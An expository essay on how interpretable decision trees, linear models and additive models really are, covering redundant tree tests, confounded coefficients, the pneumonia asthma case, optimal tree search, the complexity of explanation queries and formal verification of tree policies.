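The short path is the main argument for trees, because it seems to give the reason for a prediction as well as the calculation. But a path can contain tests that make no difference to the prediction. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) discusses a textbook tree that predicts whether somebody will read or skip a post in an online discussion. If the post is long, the tree predicts that the person skips it. If it is short and starts a new thread, the person reads it. If it is short and is a follow-up, the person reads it only if the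 author is known.

A short follow-up by a known author goes through all three tests. But the test on the thread doesn't affect the prediction, because the person would read a short post by a known author whether or not the thread was new.

Izza and colleagues define an explanation of a path as a set of its features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and that loses this guarantee if any feature is removed. Finding one means comparing the path with every path that leads to a different prediction and noting the features on which they conflict. The explanation must keep at least one conflicting feature for each of those paths. In the example, two paths end in skipping. One requires a long post, so it conflicts only on length, and the other requires an unknown author, so it conflicts only on the author. The explanation must therefore keep length and author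 but can drop the thread. A computer can do this in negligible time.

An unnecessary test can be misleading as well as tedious. Another of their examples is a published tree for a dataset on reoffending, which predicts "yes" for everybody aged 25 or under with two prior offences, whatever their juvenile record. But the path for a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes includes a test for juvenile crimes, so someone reading it might conclude that the clean juvenile record contributed to the prediction.

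No learning algorithm can always avoid such unnecessary tests. Izza and colleagues prove this with a function that is true if at least one of m inputs is true, such as an alarm that sounds when any of m sensors trips. A tree has to check the sensors one after another, so when only the last one it checks has tripped, the path has m tests even though the last alone guarantees the alarm.

To find out how common the problem is, Izza and colleagues trained trees of depth at most 6 with Interpretable AI, a tool designed to produce readable trees. Across the 30 datasets they report, the share of paths with at least one unnecessary feature ranged from 0% to 86%, with a median of about 32%. On those paths, between 17% and 45% of the features were unnecessary on average, depending on the dataset. On more complex datasets, unnecessary features sometimes outnumbered necessary ones by more than seven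 to one.

Trees that researchers had optimised to be small did no better. In published examples, between 55% and 75% of the paths had unnecessary features, and one path in a tree for tic-tac-toe had five tests where two would do. Making a tree smaller evidently does not prevent this, although these were a handful of examples chosen from papers.

The share of paths can exaggerate how often a reader would meet the problem, because some paths cover very few cases. Across the 30 datasets, the affected paths covered a median of 12% of possible inputs. In a dataset on biodegradation, they made up 30% of the paths but covered 1% of the inputs, while in one on cars they covered 89% of the inputs.

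Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. This goes too far for small trees, since a path with six tests is short even if two of them are unnecessary. Linear models can have the same problem. In the clinic's model, 2x₁ + x₂ − 5, a patient whose temperature is three degrees above normal scores at least 1 however long the illness has lasted, so the second input is unnecessary for that patient. The finding does refute the common assumption that a path through a tree is already the explanation, because a person can follow every test correctly and still be wrong about which ones mattered.

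### How large is too large

Researchers who want simulatable trees usually limit their size, but they rarely say much about how they chose the limit. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) limit ordinary decision trees to a depth of 6 in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a benchmark of 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They reason that deeper trees would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes and be difficult to interpret, but they cite no experiment with people to support this limit.

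Izza and colleagues also set the limit at six levels, but for different reasons. They wanted shallow trees that were still accurate, and found that deeper trees mostly had a larger share of paths with unnecessary tests, while shallower trees were no more accurate. The agreement between the two papers is therefore not evidence that six levels is the most people can cope with.

The limit is high by other standards. A complete tree of depth 6 has 63 tests and 64 leaves, or 190 items by the count used for LunarLander. That is about four times what Vos and Verwer's limit allows and more than nine times Lipton's figure of 20.

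Depth is also an odd thing to limit. A seventh level adds only one comparison to a prediction, so the limit cannot be meant to make single predictions easier to follow. A limit meant to keep the whole tree readable should apply to the number of leaves. The alarm with ten sensors needs a tree of depth 10, which the benchmark would exclude, but that tree has only 11 leaves and 31 items and is easy to understand at a glance.

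Billa and colleagues compare their trained trees by counting nodes, and their linear models by counting nonzero coefficients. They describe these counts as bounds on the mental effort of understanding a model, and use them only to compare models of the same family. They point out that even within a family, a polynomial model is harder to read than a plain linear one partly because some of its terms are powers or products of features, which a count of terms doesn't capture.

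Their results suggest that a stricter limit might not reduce accuracy much, in which case a limit of depth 6 permits many trees that are larger than they need to be. They compared ordinary greedy trees with trees from GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for the best small tree. The GOSDT trees had far fewer nodes and were only slightly less accurate, although they took about a hundred times as long to train.

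None of this determines the right limit, which surely depends on what the reader is doing. Lipton left "reasonable" time undefined and called it subjective. A doctor checking one recommendation can use a tree with a thousand leaves if each test makes sense. An engineer who has to approve a policy before anyone uses it must read the whole tree, and may start making mistakes at 30 leaves or at 100. Counting operations cannot settle which, because it measures how much work is required, not how much people can do reliably.

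## Reading the parts of a model and knowing how it was trained

A nurse could reliably score patients with the clinic's linear model, 2x₁ + x₂ − 5, without knowing what its parts mean. Decomposability, in Lipton's sense, requires every part of the model, including the 2, to have an intuitive meaning. The parts of both linear models and trees have narrower meanings than they seem to.

### What a coefficient means

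A coefficient in a linear model is the change in the output when one input rises by one unit and the others stay the same. If the coefficient for temperature is 2, and two patients have been ill for equally long, the one whose temperature is a degree higher scores 2 points more. This is exactly true of the model for every such pair.

The size of a coefficient depends on the units of its variable. If the clinic recorded the length of the illness in hours instead of days, the coefficient would fall from 1 to 1/24, but every patient would get the same score. In the MountainCar policy, the coefficient is −30.830 on velocity and 0.969 on position, but their largest effects on the score for pushing left are much closer. The car's speed never exceeds 0.07, so velocity changes the score by at most about 2.2 points. Position, which runs from −1.2 to 0.6, changes it by up to about 1.2.

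A single coefficient in a policy may be meaningless on its own. Adding 30.830v to all three MountainCar scores removes velocity from the score for pushing left, but it doesn't change any of the policy's choices, because the highest score stays the highest. Only the differences between the scores matter, so a reader has to compare the coefficients on the same input across actions.

The condition that "the other inputs stay the same" can make coefficients misleading when inputs are correlated. Suppose the clinic takes every temperature twice, with an ear thermometer and an oral one, and the two always agree. Coefficients of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 5 and −3 then give every patient the same score. The −3 is how much the score would change if a patient's oral temperature rose by one degree while the ear temperature stayed the same. The clinic has never seen this happen, so the −3 is not evidence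 that a high oral temperature is a good sign.

Leaving an input out of a model can be just as misleading. Lipton's example is a model of flu risk, where a missing input can flip the sign of the weight on vaccination. Some invented numbers illustrate how this happens.

| Group | People | Flu cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, unvaccinated | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Young, vaccinated | 200 | 10 | 5% |
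| Old, unvaccinated | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Old, vaccinated | 800 | 200 | 25% |

Within each age group, the vaccinated have a rate five percentage points lower. But among all 1,000 vaccinated people there are 210 cases, compared with 140 among the 1,000 unvaccinated. Let v be 1 for a vaccinated person and 0 otherwise, and let a be 1 for an old person and 0 for a young one. The best-fitting linear models without and with age are

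risk = 0.14 + 0.07v

risk = 0.10 − 0.05v + 0.20a.

Old people make up 80% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated, a difference of 0.6, and being old adds 0.20 to the risk. The vaccine's coefficient in the first model includes the extra risk from this age difference, so it is −0.05 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.07.

Both models are valid predictors. Somebody who knows only that a person is vaccinated should expect a higher risk, because that person is probably old. But it is a mistake to read 0.07 as the effect of the vaccine. The second model gives that effect only if the vaccinated and unvaccinated don't differ in any other relevant way. Besides age, Lipton mentions infancy and immunodeficiency.

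### What a node means

A change of units is less likely to mislead someone reading a tree than someone reading a linear model. If the clinic switches from days to hours, the test x₂ ≤ 2 becomes x₂ ≤ 48, and readers are unlikely to mistake the 48 for a measure of importance.

Decision trees do no better than linear models when an input is missing. A tree that predicts the flu rate without age as an input tests whether a person is vaccinated, and predicts 21% for the vaccinated and 14% for everybody else, which is as misleading as the linear model's coefficient of 0.07. Lipton left open whether the tests in a tree are less fragile than the weights in a linear model, but in his own example they are not.

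Adding age produces a tree with four leaves, and its designer can test either age or vaccination first. If age comes first, each age branch then splits on vaccination, and the vaccinated have the lower flu rate in both. If vaccination comes first, the vaccinated branch has the higher overall rate, and a reader has to compare leaves on opposite sides of the tree to see that vaccination goes with less flu within each age group. The two trees make the same predictions for everyone, but they leave different impressions because people read a tree from the top.

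A node's meaning also depends on the tests above it. In the clinic's first tree, the test x₂ ≤ 2 applies only to patients whose temperature is more than one degree above normal, so it doesn't show whether the length of the illness matters for other patients. A test at the fifth level applies only to patients who meet four earlier conditions, and a doctor may not recognise them as a meaningful group. But this dependence also lets a tree represent an effect that exists only in some patients, which a single coefficient cannot do.

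Correlated inputs cause a different problem in trees. With the two thermometers, a tree might split on ear temperature and never on oral temperature, because the second split would divide the patients in the same way. Somebody reading the tree could conclude that oral temperature has nothing to do with the decision to order a test. A linear model may give correlated inputs strange coefficients, but it usually includes them.

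Neither decision trees nor linear models are interpretable if their inputs are meaningless. A greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 inputs. A tree's condition "pixel 3,407 is at most 0.4" is easy to read but explains nothing, because the object shown at that pixel will be somewhere else in the next image. A linear model's weight on that pixel is equally uninformative. Researchers who want readable policies for video games therefore often replace the screen with a list of objects.

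### Additive models

A generalized additive model (GAM) keeps one separate term for each input, as a linear model does, but lets each term be a curve. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, write it as

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ),

where E[y] is the expected output and g converts it to a convenient scale, such as log-odds for a probability. If every f is a straight line, this is an ordinary linear model. Otherwise, a reader looks at the graph of each f to see how that input raises or lowers the prediction. The version they use, called GA²M, also includes some terms that depend on two inputs, which a reader can view as heat maps. The training procedure fits the single-input curves first. It then ranks all possible pairs by how well they account for the remaining errors, and uses held-out data to decide how many to keep.

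Their case against opaque models comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but another system, which produced readable rules, had learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk, the pattern Lipton cites. This pattern arose because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care.

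The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining without the asthma input, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression instead, even though it was less accurate, because they could change its weight on asthma.

This is the same problem as in the vaccination example, but the missing variable is intensive care instead of age. Unlike age, intensive care can't be added as an input to fix the problem, because it comes after the decision that the model is supposed to inform. Somebody who knows medicine has to notice that the term is wrong.

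Caruana and colleagues trained a GA²M on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients. It had 56 terms, one for each of the 46 inputs and 10 for pairs of inputs. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with similar ones for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which they suspected had the same cause. A doctor can delete such a term or redraw its graph. Because each term averages zero over the training patients, deleting one does not bias the remaining predictions.

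The old rule-based system had not revealed all of this. Caruana notes in a talk abstract, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that the system learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease, and that the researchers recognised those patterns only when they saw the additive model. A tree is also a set of rules, so an input's absence from a tree is not evidence that the data contain no pattern involving that input.

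The GA²M was also accurate. Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The GA²M scored 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. They did not test an individual decision tree. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, so the asthma pattern that makes the model dangerous also appears in the test data, and correcting the asthma term would probably lower the model's score slightly.

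Someone can read a curve correctly and still not know why it has that shape. The curve for age rises sharply at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first rise could reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, but they cannot rule out overfitting or the influence of other inputs. They also warn that adding or removing inputs and retraining would change some of the other graphs. A GAM can therefore be misread in the same way as a linear model.

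The curves also extend into ranges where there are no data. No patient in the pneumonia data had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, because the hospitals had entered normal rates as zero, but the graph still passes through that range. To test how far the curves can be trusted in such ranges, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, removed whole regions from the training data. They then tested their own additive model and LightGBM, which combines many trees, in the gaps. The additive model lost accuracy there on all 22 datasets they kept for the comparison, but it lost less than LightGBM on 18 of them.

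A GAM can also have too many terms for anyone to take in all the graphs. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000 terms. A doctor can sort the terms by how much they add to one patient's risk. Caruana and colleagues say that often fewer than 100 matter for a given patient, but that is still a lot to read.

Later benchmarks confirm that GAMs can be accurate, at least on data in tables. On 137 regression datasets, where the output is a number, Billa and colleagues found that a boosted GAM came first among the interpretable methods, well ahead of single trees, with plain linear models near the bottom. On 79 classification datasets it had only a slight advantage, and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, Kruschel and colleagues found GAMs competitive with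 random forests, boosted trees and neural networks on 20 datasets. Dimitriadis and colleagues' own model ranked 11th of 29 methods for regression and 7th of 32 for classification on a collection of 300 datasets.

However, that model includes a term for every pair of inputs. With 30 inputs it would have 435 pairwise terms, whereas the pneumonia model had 10. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that leaving out the pairwise terms made the model less accurate, so the good ranking does not apply to the version that is easiest to read.

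GAMs do worst when the effect of one input depends on several others, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out. A stairwell with a switch at each end is a simple case. The light is on when exactly one switch is up, a rule that logicians call exclusive or (XOR). Write s(a, b) for the score an additive model gives to switch positions a and b, each 0 or 1. Since s is a sum of separate terms,

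s(0, 0) + s(1, 1) = s(0, 1) + s(1, 0).

The score would have to be positive for both cases on the right and negative for both on the left, which is impossible. Adding one pairwise term solves the problem, but a light with three switches would need a term that combines all three. A tree represents the two-switch rule exactly with four leaves and the three-switch rule with eight.

### Fitting a linear model

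Whether a training procedure would find that four-leaf tree is a question about algorithmic transparency. Here linear models have the better reputation, and for ordinary linear regression they deserve it. The standard method, least squares, chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

(y₁ − w·x₁ − b)² + … + (yₙ − w·xₙ − b)²,

where xᵢ holds the inputs for case i and yᵢ is the right answer. As a function of the weights, this sum is shaped like a bowl. It has a single lowest point as long as no input is an exact weighted sum of the others and a constant, which requires at least as many cases as there are coefficients. Any correct method of minimising it then gives the same answer.

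Lipton does not mention this condition, which fails when two thermometers always agree. The bowl then becomes a valley with a level floor, where the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3) all give the same minimum error. The usual remedy is to add a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. For any positive λ, the solution is again unique and divides the weight equally between the two thermometers.

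Even a unique solution can be unreliable. If the two thermometers' readings have a correlation of 0.99, least squares has one solution, but the standard error of each coefficient is about seven times what it would be if the readings were uncorrelated. A new sample of patients could produce very different weights but nearly the same predictions. In logistic regression, if some weighted sum separates the two classes perfectly, no best set of weights exists, because larger weights always fit slightly better.

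### Growing a tree one split at a time

The best-known method for training trees is CART, which Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. For two classes, it typically measures how mixed a group of cases is by the Gini impurity, 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of cases in one class. The impurity is 0 for a group with only one class and 0.5 for an even mix. To split a group, CART tries every input and, for each input, every threshold halfway between two neighbouring values. It chooses the split that gives the lowest average impurity across the two resulting groups, weighted by their size. It then splits each of those groups in the same way and never reconsiders an earlier split.

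In the stairwell light example, suppose the data contain 25 observations of each combination of switch positions. The light is on in 50 of the 100 observations, so the impurity is 0.5. Splitting on either switch alone produces two groups in which the light is on exactly half the time, so the impurity remains 0.5, even though splitting on both switches would predict the light perfectly. A program that splits only when doing so lowers the impurity will stop with a single leaf that is right half the time.

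An irrelevant input makes the problem worse. Suppose it was raining in 50 of the observations, and by chance the light was on in 26 of those and in 24 of the dry ones. Splitting on rain gives an impurity of 2 × 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.4992, which is lower than 0.5, so CART tests for rain first. A tree limited to two levels then has only one more test on each branch and, if the observations are otherwise spread evenly, gets 52 of the 100 right. A tree that tests one switch and then the other gets all of them right.

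Real data are rarely so symmetrical, and CART usually finds something useful. But a person who sees rain at the root of the tree would naturally assume it is the most important input.

### Searching for the best tree

The alternative is to search for the tree of a given size that makes the fewest errors on the training data. In *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound*, Brita, van der Linden and Demirović (2025) cite Hyafil and Rivest's 1976 proof that this problem is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

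The search is easier than it first appears because, once the root is fixed, the two sides are separate problems. Let V(D, d) be the fewest errors that a tree of depth d can make on the data D. Then

V(D, d) = min [V(D_left, d − 1) + V(D_right, d − 1)],

where the minimum is over all possible splits at the root. With ten continuous inputs and 1,000 patients there are almost 10,000 possible splits, so each extra level multiplies the work of a plain search by several thousand.

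Brita and colleagues' algorithm, ConTree, avoids most of that work. Suppose the best tree so far makes 10 errors, and the best tree with a root threshold of 0.8 degrees makes 40. Moving the threshold past one patient sends only that patient to the other side, which can remove at most one error. ConTree can therefore skip every threshold within 30 patients of this one, because a tree with any of those thresholds would still make at least 10 errors.

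Before ConTree, most exact methods could not handle trees deeper than three. Many also needed each continuous input reduced to a few yes-or-no questions, so their trees were optimal only for the simplified data. Brita and colleagues describe ConTree as the first method to find optimal trees of depth four in reasonable time without such simplification, except on small datasets. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) also gives a depth of four as the usual limit. According to *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026), stopping this kind of exact search early typically leaves an incomplete or unbalanced tree, which can be worse than a greedy one.

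Other researchers accept trees that are nearly optimal. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) presents a method that searches all combinations of splits near the root and chooses the lower splits greedily. Zou, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees*, choose each split by checking how well CART would do below it, then improve the lower splits in the same way. They trained trees of depth eight on up to 60 million cases. They guarantee the best tree only at a depth of two, but on 42 small datasets, their trees of depth three were on average within 0.58 percentage points of the best possible training accuracy.

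The benefit of a better search depends on how large the tree may be. Under the same size limit, Brita and colleagues' trees were about 5% more accurate than CART's on new data. The greedy trees that slightly outperformed optimal ones in Billa and colleagues' benchmark were much larger. Greedy training therefore seems to reduce accuracy mainly when a tree has to stay small, as it does when people want to read it. Exact methods now cover many of the trees that a person could plausibly read in full, since a tree of depth four has at most 16 leaves.

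An exact method guarantees that no tree within the limit makes fewer errors on the training data, but more than one tree may achieve this minimum. For the stairwell light, testing either switch first gives a perfect tree. So even the best training procedure for trees lacks the unique solution that Lipton credits to linear models. The guarantee also applies only to learning from labelled examples, and training a tree policy from reward is harder still.

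### When the first test changes

A small change in the training data can also change a tree a great deal. Suppose half of 100 patients have some disease. Of the 50 who have it, 40 have a fever and 39 have a cough. Of the 50 who do not, 10 have a fever and 10 have a cough. Splitting on fever gives an impurity of 0.320 and splitting on cough gives 0.332, so CART tests for fever first. Now suppose two of the patients with the disease were wrongly recorded as having a fever. Correcting these records raises the impurity for fever to 0.343, so the new tree tests for cough first.

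The rest of the tree changes too. If fever and cough occur independently within each group, about a third of the patients end up on a different side of the root, so CART chooses all the later tests for different sets of people. The first test alone would have misclassified 20 patients before the correction and 21 after it. The tree's accuracy has barely changed, but a reader would now name a different symptom as the main sign of the disease.

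Zou and colleagues, citing Dwyer and Holte, write that the root typically has the most influence on a tree's errors because every case passes through it. That makes the root the worst place for a near-tie. CART has to choose either fever or cough, whereas the weights of a linear model with both as inputs would shift only a little after the same correction, unless the two were almost perfectly correlated.

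How much this instability matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Despite it, either tree describes exactly how the clinic would decide if it used that tree. But a doctor who wants to learn about the disease should not conclude much from a test in the tree if two faulty readings could have led to a different one. Rudin hopes to find a simple model among the many that are nearly equal, but having so many also makes it risky to treat any one of them as a discovery. Instability also creates work for an organisation that retrains its model every month, because whoever approved the old tree may have to read the new one from the beginning.

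Exact search prevents an early mistake from spoiling the rest of the tree, but it can still switch between two trees with almost the same number of errors when the data change. A more direct remedy is to retrain the model on many random samples of the data and see what stays the same. Caruana and colleagues suggest doing this to check whether the rise in risk at 86 is real. For a tree, one could count how often each input appears at the root.

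They also trained their pneumonia model on 100 such samples and averaged the results, a technique called bagging. They drew error bars on each curve to show how much it varied. This works well for additive and linear models, because averaging 100 curves or weights gives a single curve or weight. Averaging 100 trees also makes their predictions steadier, but the resulting ensemble can't be read as a single tree.

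## Which questions about a model can be computed or proved

People who cannot read a whole model can still have a computer answer questions about it, such as which symptoms would have to change for a patient to get a different decision. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare classes of models by how hard such questions are to answer. They call one class of models more interpretable than another with respect to a question if answering it falls into an easier complexity class for the first. The method needs no human subjects. They used it to test the customary ranking and found that neural networks do come last, but that trees do not rank above linear models.

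### Three questions about one patient

Suppose a clinic records whether a patient has a cough, a fever and a rash. It orders a blood test for anyone who has a cough, and for anyone who has both a fever and a rash. A decision tree can apply this rule by checking for cough, then fever, then rash. A linear model can compute 2c + f + r − 1.5, where each letter is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and order the test if the result is positive. The two models give the same result for all eight combinations of symptoms. One patient has all three symptoms, so the clinic orders the test.

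The first question is how few features would have to change to reverse the decision. Here the answer is two, because without the cough the patient would still have a fever and a rash. The second is which features are enough to guarantee the decision whatever the others are. Researchers call such a set a sufficient reason, and the smallest one here is the cough alone. The third is how many ways of filling in the unknown features lead to a blood test when only some features are known. If the clinic knows only that a patient has a fever, three of the four combinations of cough and rash lead to a test.

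The first question is easy to answer for both models. For the tree, a computer looks at each leaf with the opposite decision and counts the conditions on its path that the patient does not meet. There are two such leaves, and the patient fails two conditions on the path to each. For the linear model, the computer reverses features one at a time, starting with the one that most strongly supports the decision. Removing the cough lowers the score from 2.5 to 0.5, and then removing the fever lowers it to −0.5.

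The second question is easy only for the linear model, where the computer fixes the strongest supporting features first. With the cough fixed, the score is always at least 0.5. A tree has no such ordering. As in Izza and colleagues' method, a sufficient reason must include at least one feature that conflicts with each path to the opposite decision. Dropping features one at a time leads to a set that cannot be reduced further, but a smaller set may exist. For example, fever and rash together guarantee the blood test and neither can be dropped, yet the cough alone also guarantees it. Finding the smallest set means ruling out all the opposing paths with as few features as possible, which is hard when there are many paths.

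The third question is easier to answer for the tree. If the patient has a fever, the leaf for cough covers two completions, with and without a rash, and the leaf for fever and rash without a cough covers one, for a total of three. For a linear model, the computer has to count the combinations of weights whose sum exceeds a threshold, and Barceló and colleagues prove that this is as hard as counting the ways to fill a knapsack.

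The table gives their results, including those for a fourth question, whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason. The tree-like diagrams are free binary decision diagrams, which are trees whose branches may rejoin but in which no path tests the same feature twice.

| Question | Tree-like diagrams | Linear classifiers | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse the decision | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
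| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Number of completions with a given outcome | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. For coNP-complete problems, a computer can quickly check a counterexample instead. Most researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would stay hard even for a machine that solved every NP problem instantly, and that #P-complete counting problems are harder still.

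Trees and linear models therefore cannot be ranked overall, because trees are better for counting completions and linear models are better for finding the smallest sufficient reason. Neither has an advantage on the other two questions. The hardness result for the smallest sufficient reason holds even for ordinary trees, so the rejoining branches do not cause the hardness.

### How much the hardness results matter

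The disadvantage of linear models is smaller than it appears in the table. Barceló and colleagues show that if the weights are small whole numbers, a computer can count the completions efficiently by keeping a tally of how many combinations reach each total. For arbitrary weights, it can efficiently approximate the count to any desired accuracy. Neither can be done efficiently for MLPs under standard assumptions.

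The disadvantage of trees also disappears at the sizes people can read. A tree with 16 leaves tests at most 15 features, so a computer can find the smallest sufficient reason by trying all 32,768 subsets. NP-completeness describes how the work grows in the worst case as trees get larger, which matters only for trees too large to read.

A more serious problem is that complexity theory measures the work relative to the size of the model. In the earlier example of paired conditions, a tree for 20 pairs needs more than a million leaves, while the neural network needs 81 parameters. Counting completions takes time polynomial in the size of the tree, but the tree is already very large. The table compares a tree and a network of similar size, but a designer has to choose between models that do the same job.

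The same approach can be used to compare neural networks. Barceló and colleagues use a finer classification of hard problems to show that MLPs with 6 layers are more interpretable than MLPs with 36 when the question is how few changes reverse the decision. The proof limits the number of digits in each weight and relies on an unproven but standard kind of assumption about complexity classes. They describe their work as a study of how a formal notion of interpretability correlates with folk wisdom about a subjective one, and they do not claim that any of these results measure human understanding.

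### One decision or the whole model

All four questions concern a particular input or part of one. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) ask similar questions about the whole model. A global sufficient reason is a set of features that determines the output for every input. For the clinic, this set contains all three symptoms, because each one changes the output for some patient.

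Finding a smallest sufficient reason for a single decision is NP-complete for trees but takes polynomial time for linear models. For the whole model, the order reverses, and the problem takes polynomial time for trees but is coNP-complete for linear models. Both problems are hard for neural networks, although the whole-model problem is the easier of the two, as it is for trees.

Bassan and colleagues prove that every model has only one global sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped. A computer can therefore find the smallest sufficient set for a tree by starting with all the features and going through them in any order, dropping each one if the remaining set is still sufficient. To check a set, it compares every pair of leaves with different outputs. The set is sufficient if, in each pair, the paths to the two leaves require incompatible values for at least one feature in the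 set.

In a linear model, a feature with a small weight can change a decision only if some combination of the other features brings the score close enough to zero for that weight to flip the score's sign. Finding out whether such a combination exists can require solving the subset-sum problem, which is to determine whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. Someone who has read every weight may therefore still not know whether a feature ever affects a decision.

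For this question, it is computationally easier to explain a whole tree than one of its decisions, while for linear models it is easier to explain a single decision. A person reading a large tree finds one decision easier to explain than the whole tree, so computational difficulty and difficulty for a human reader evidently have different causes.

### Explanations that hold most of the time

A sufficient reason may be too long to be useful because it must rule out every exception. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) gives the example of an approved loan. An explanation that guarantees the approval might have to fix six features, including income, debt and length of employment. But perhaps only 2% of applicants with the same income and debt would get a different decision. Most people would prefer the shorter explanation that uses just those two features.

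A probabilistic sufficient reason with threshold δ is a set of features that, once fixed, preserves the decision in at least a share δ of the completions. In the clinic example, knowing about the fever alone is enough at a threshold of 75%. For trees, these relaxed explanations are harder to find than explanations that allow no exceptions. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find even a set from which no feature can be dropped. When no exceptions are allowed, this can be done in polynomial time.

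The usual method of dropping features one at a time fails because dropping one feature can push the probability below the threshold and dropping more can bring it back up. One of their examples amounts to a tree over three yes-or-no features that outputs "yes" unless exactly two of them are present. For an input with all three, fixing every feature guarantees a "yes", and dropping any one reduces the probability of a "yes" to 1/2. With nothing fixed, the probability rises to 5/8, because five of the eight possible inputs get a "yes". At a threshold of 5/8, the method would therefore stop with all three features, although the empty set qualifies.

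Arenas and colleagues also identify cases where the problem is tractable, such as monotone trees, in which adding a feature never turns a "yes" into a "no". They report that SAT solvers, programs that search for values satisfying a logical formula, can handle practical instances of the general problem. But in theory, even approximating the size of the smallest probabilistic reason is hard for trees, according to *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023). *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) presents an efficient algorithm for an approximate version of the problem for linear models and suggests that they might be easier to explain than trees.

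The answer changes again when the question is about the whole model. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) average the probability over all inputs and show that fixing another feature never lowers this average. A computer can therefore safely drop features one at a time, which takes polynomial time for trees with independent features. If the average covers only a fixed dataset, the method takes polynomial time for any model that computes its predictions efficiently, including a neural network, so trees have no advantage over networks by this measure.

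So the ranking depends on which question is asked, whether it concerns one decision or all of them, and whether exceptions are allowed. Choosing one combination to define interpretability would be arbitrary.

### Proving properties of a tree policy

Someone who must approve a policy may care more about proving that it never does something dangerous than about explaining its decisions. Formal verification means proving such a property for every possible state, whereas testing checks only a sample. Trees are well suited to formal verification because each leaf covers a box in state space.

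Suppose a lander must never push downwards when it is close to the ground. The dangerous states also form a box, with height below some limit and every other feature unrestricted. A computer can check whether this box overlaps the box of any leaf whose action is to push downwards. Two boxes overlap if their ranges overlap on every feature, so a tree with L leaves and p features takes at most about Lp range comparisons.

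The same idea shows how far a state can change before the decision changes. In the clinic's first tree, the patient with a temperature 1.5 degrees above normal and three days of illness gets a blood test. The nearest leaf with the opposite decision starts at one degree, 0.5 away, and the other such leaf is one day away. The decision stays the same as long as neither number changes by 0.5 or more. Researchers call this distance, here 0.5, the robustness of the policy at that state.

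Linear policies are also easy to verify. The states in which a linear policy chooses an action satisfy one linear inequality for each other action, and standard software solves such systems quickly. For example, we can check whether a MountainCar policy ever pushes left while the car is moving right. The one-test tree never does this, by construction, but the linear policy does at position 0.2 and velocity 0.01, where its scores are 0.46 for left, −0.45 for doing nothing and −0.02 for right.

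Neural networks are harder to verify because each hidden unit is either off (outputting zero) or on, and each on-off pattern gives a different linear function. With 16 hidden units, there can be up to 65,536 patterns. Verification tools avoid checking every pattern, but the problem is coNP-complete, so the worst case is still hard.

### What Bastani and colleagues verified

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) used an algorithm called VIPER to train decision trees to copy other controllers, mostly neural networks, and then verified several of the resulting tree policies. Their most complete proof is for a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a ball bounces around a box and the player loses if the paddle isn't under the ball when it reaches the bottom. The state consists of five numbers, which give the ball's position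 and velocity and the paddle's position.

Bastani and colleagues proved that the policy never loses by showing that a ball that starts in the upper half of the box always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument then applies again, so the proof doesn't have to look infinitely far ahead. Each leaf fixes the paddle's action, and the ball moves in straight lines between bounces, so within each region of state space the next state is a linear function of the current one. The researchers chained 40 such steps into one formula and added the condition that the ball fails to return. Z3, a general-purpose solver for logical formulas with arithmetic, then searched for a starting state that satisfies the formula; if there is none, the ball always returns and the policy never loses.

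Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The tests had not revealed this flaw, and the 31-node tree had achieved the maximum average score over 50 games. Bastani and colleagues repaired it either by adding a test at the top of the tree or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either repair, Z3 proved that the policy never loses, and each verification took less than five seconds.

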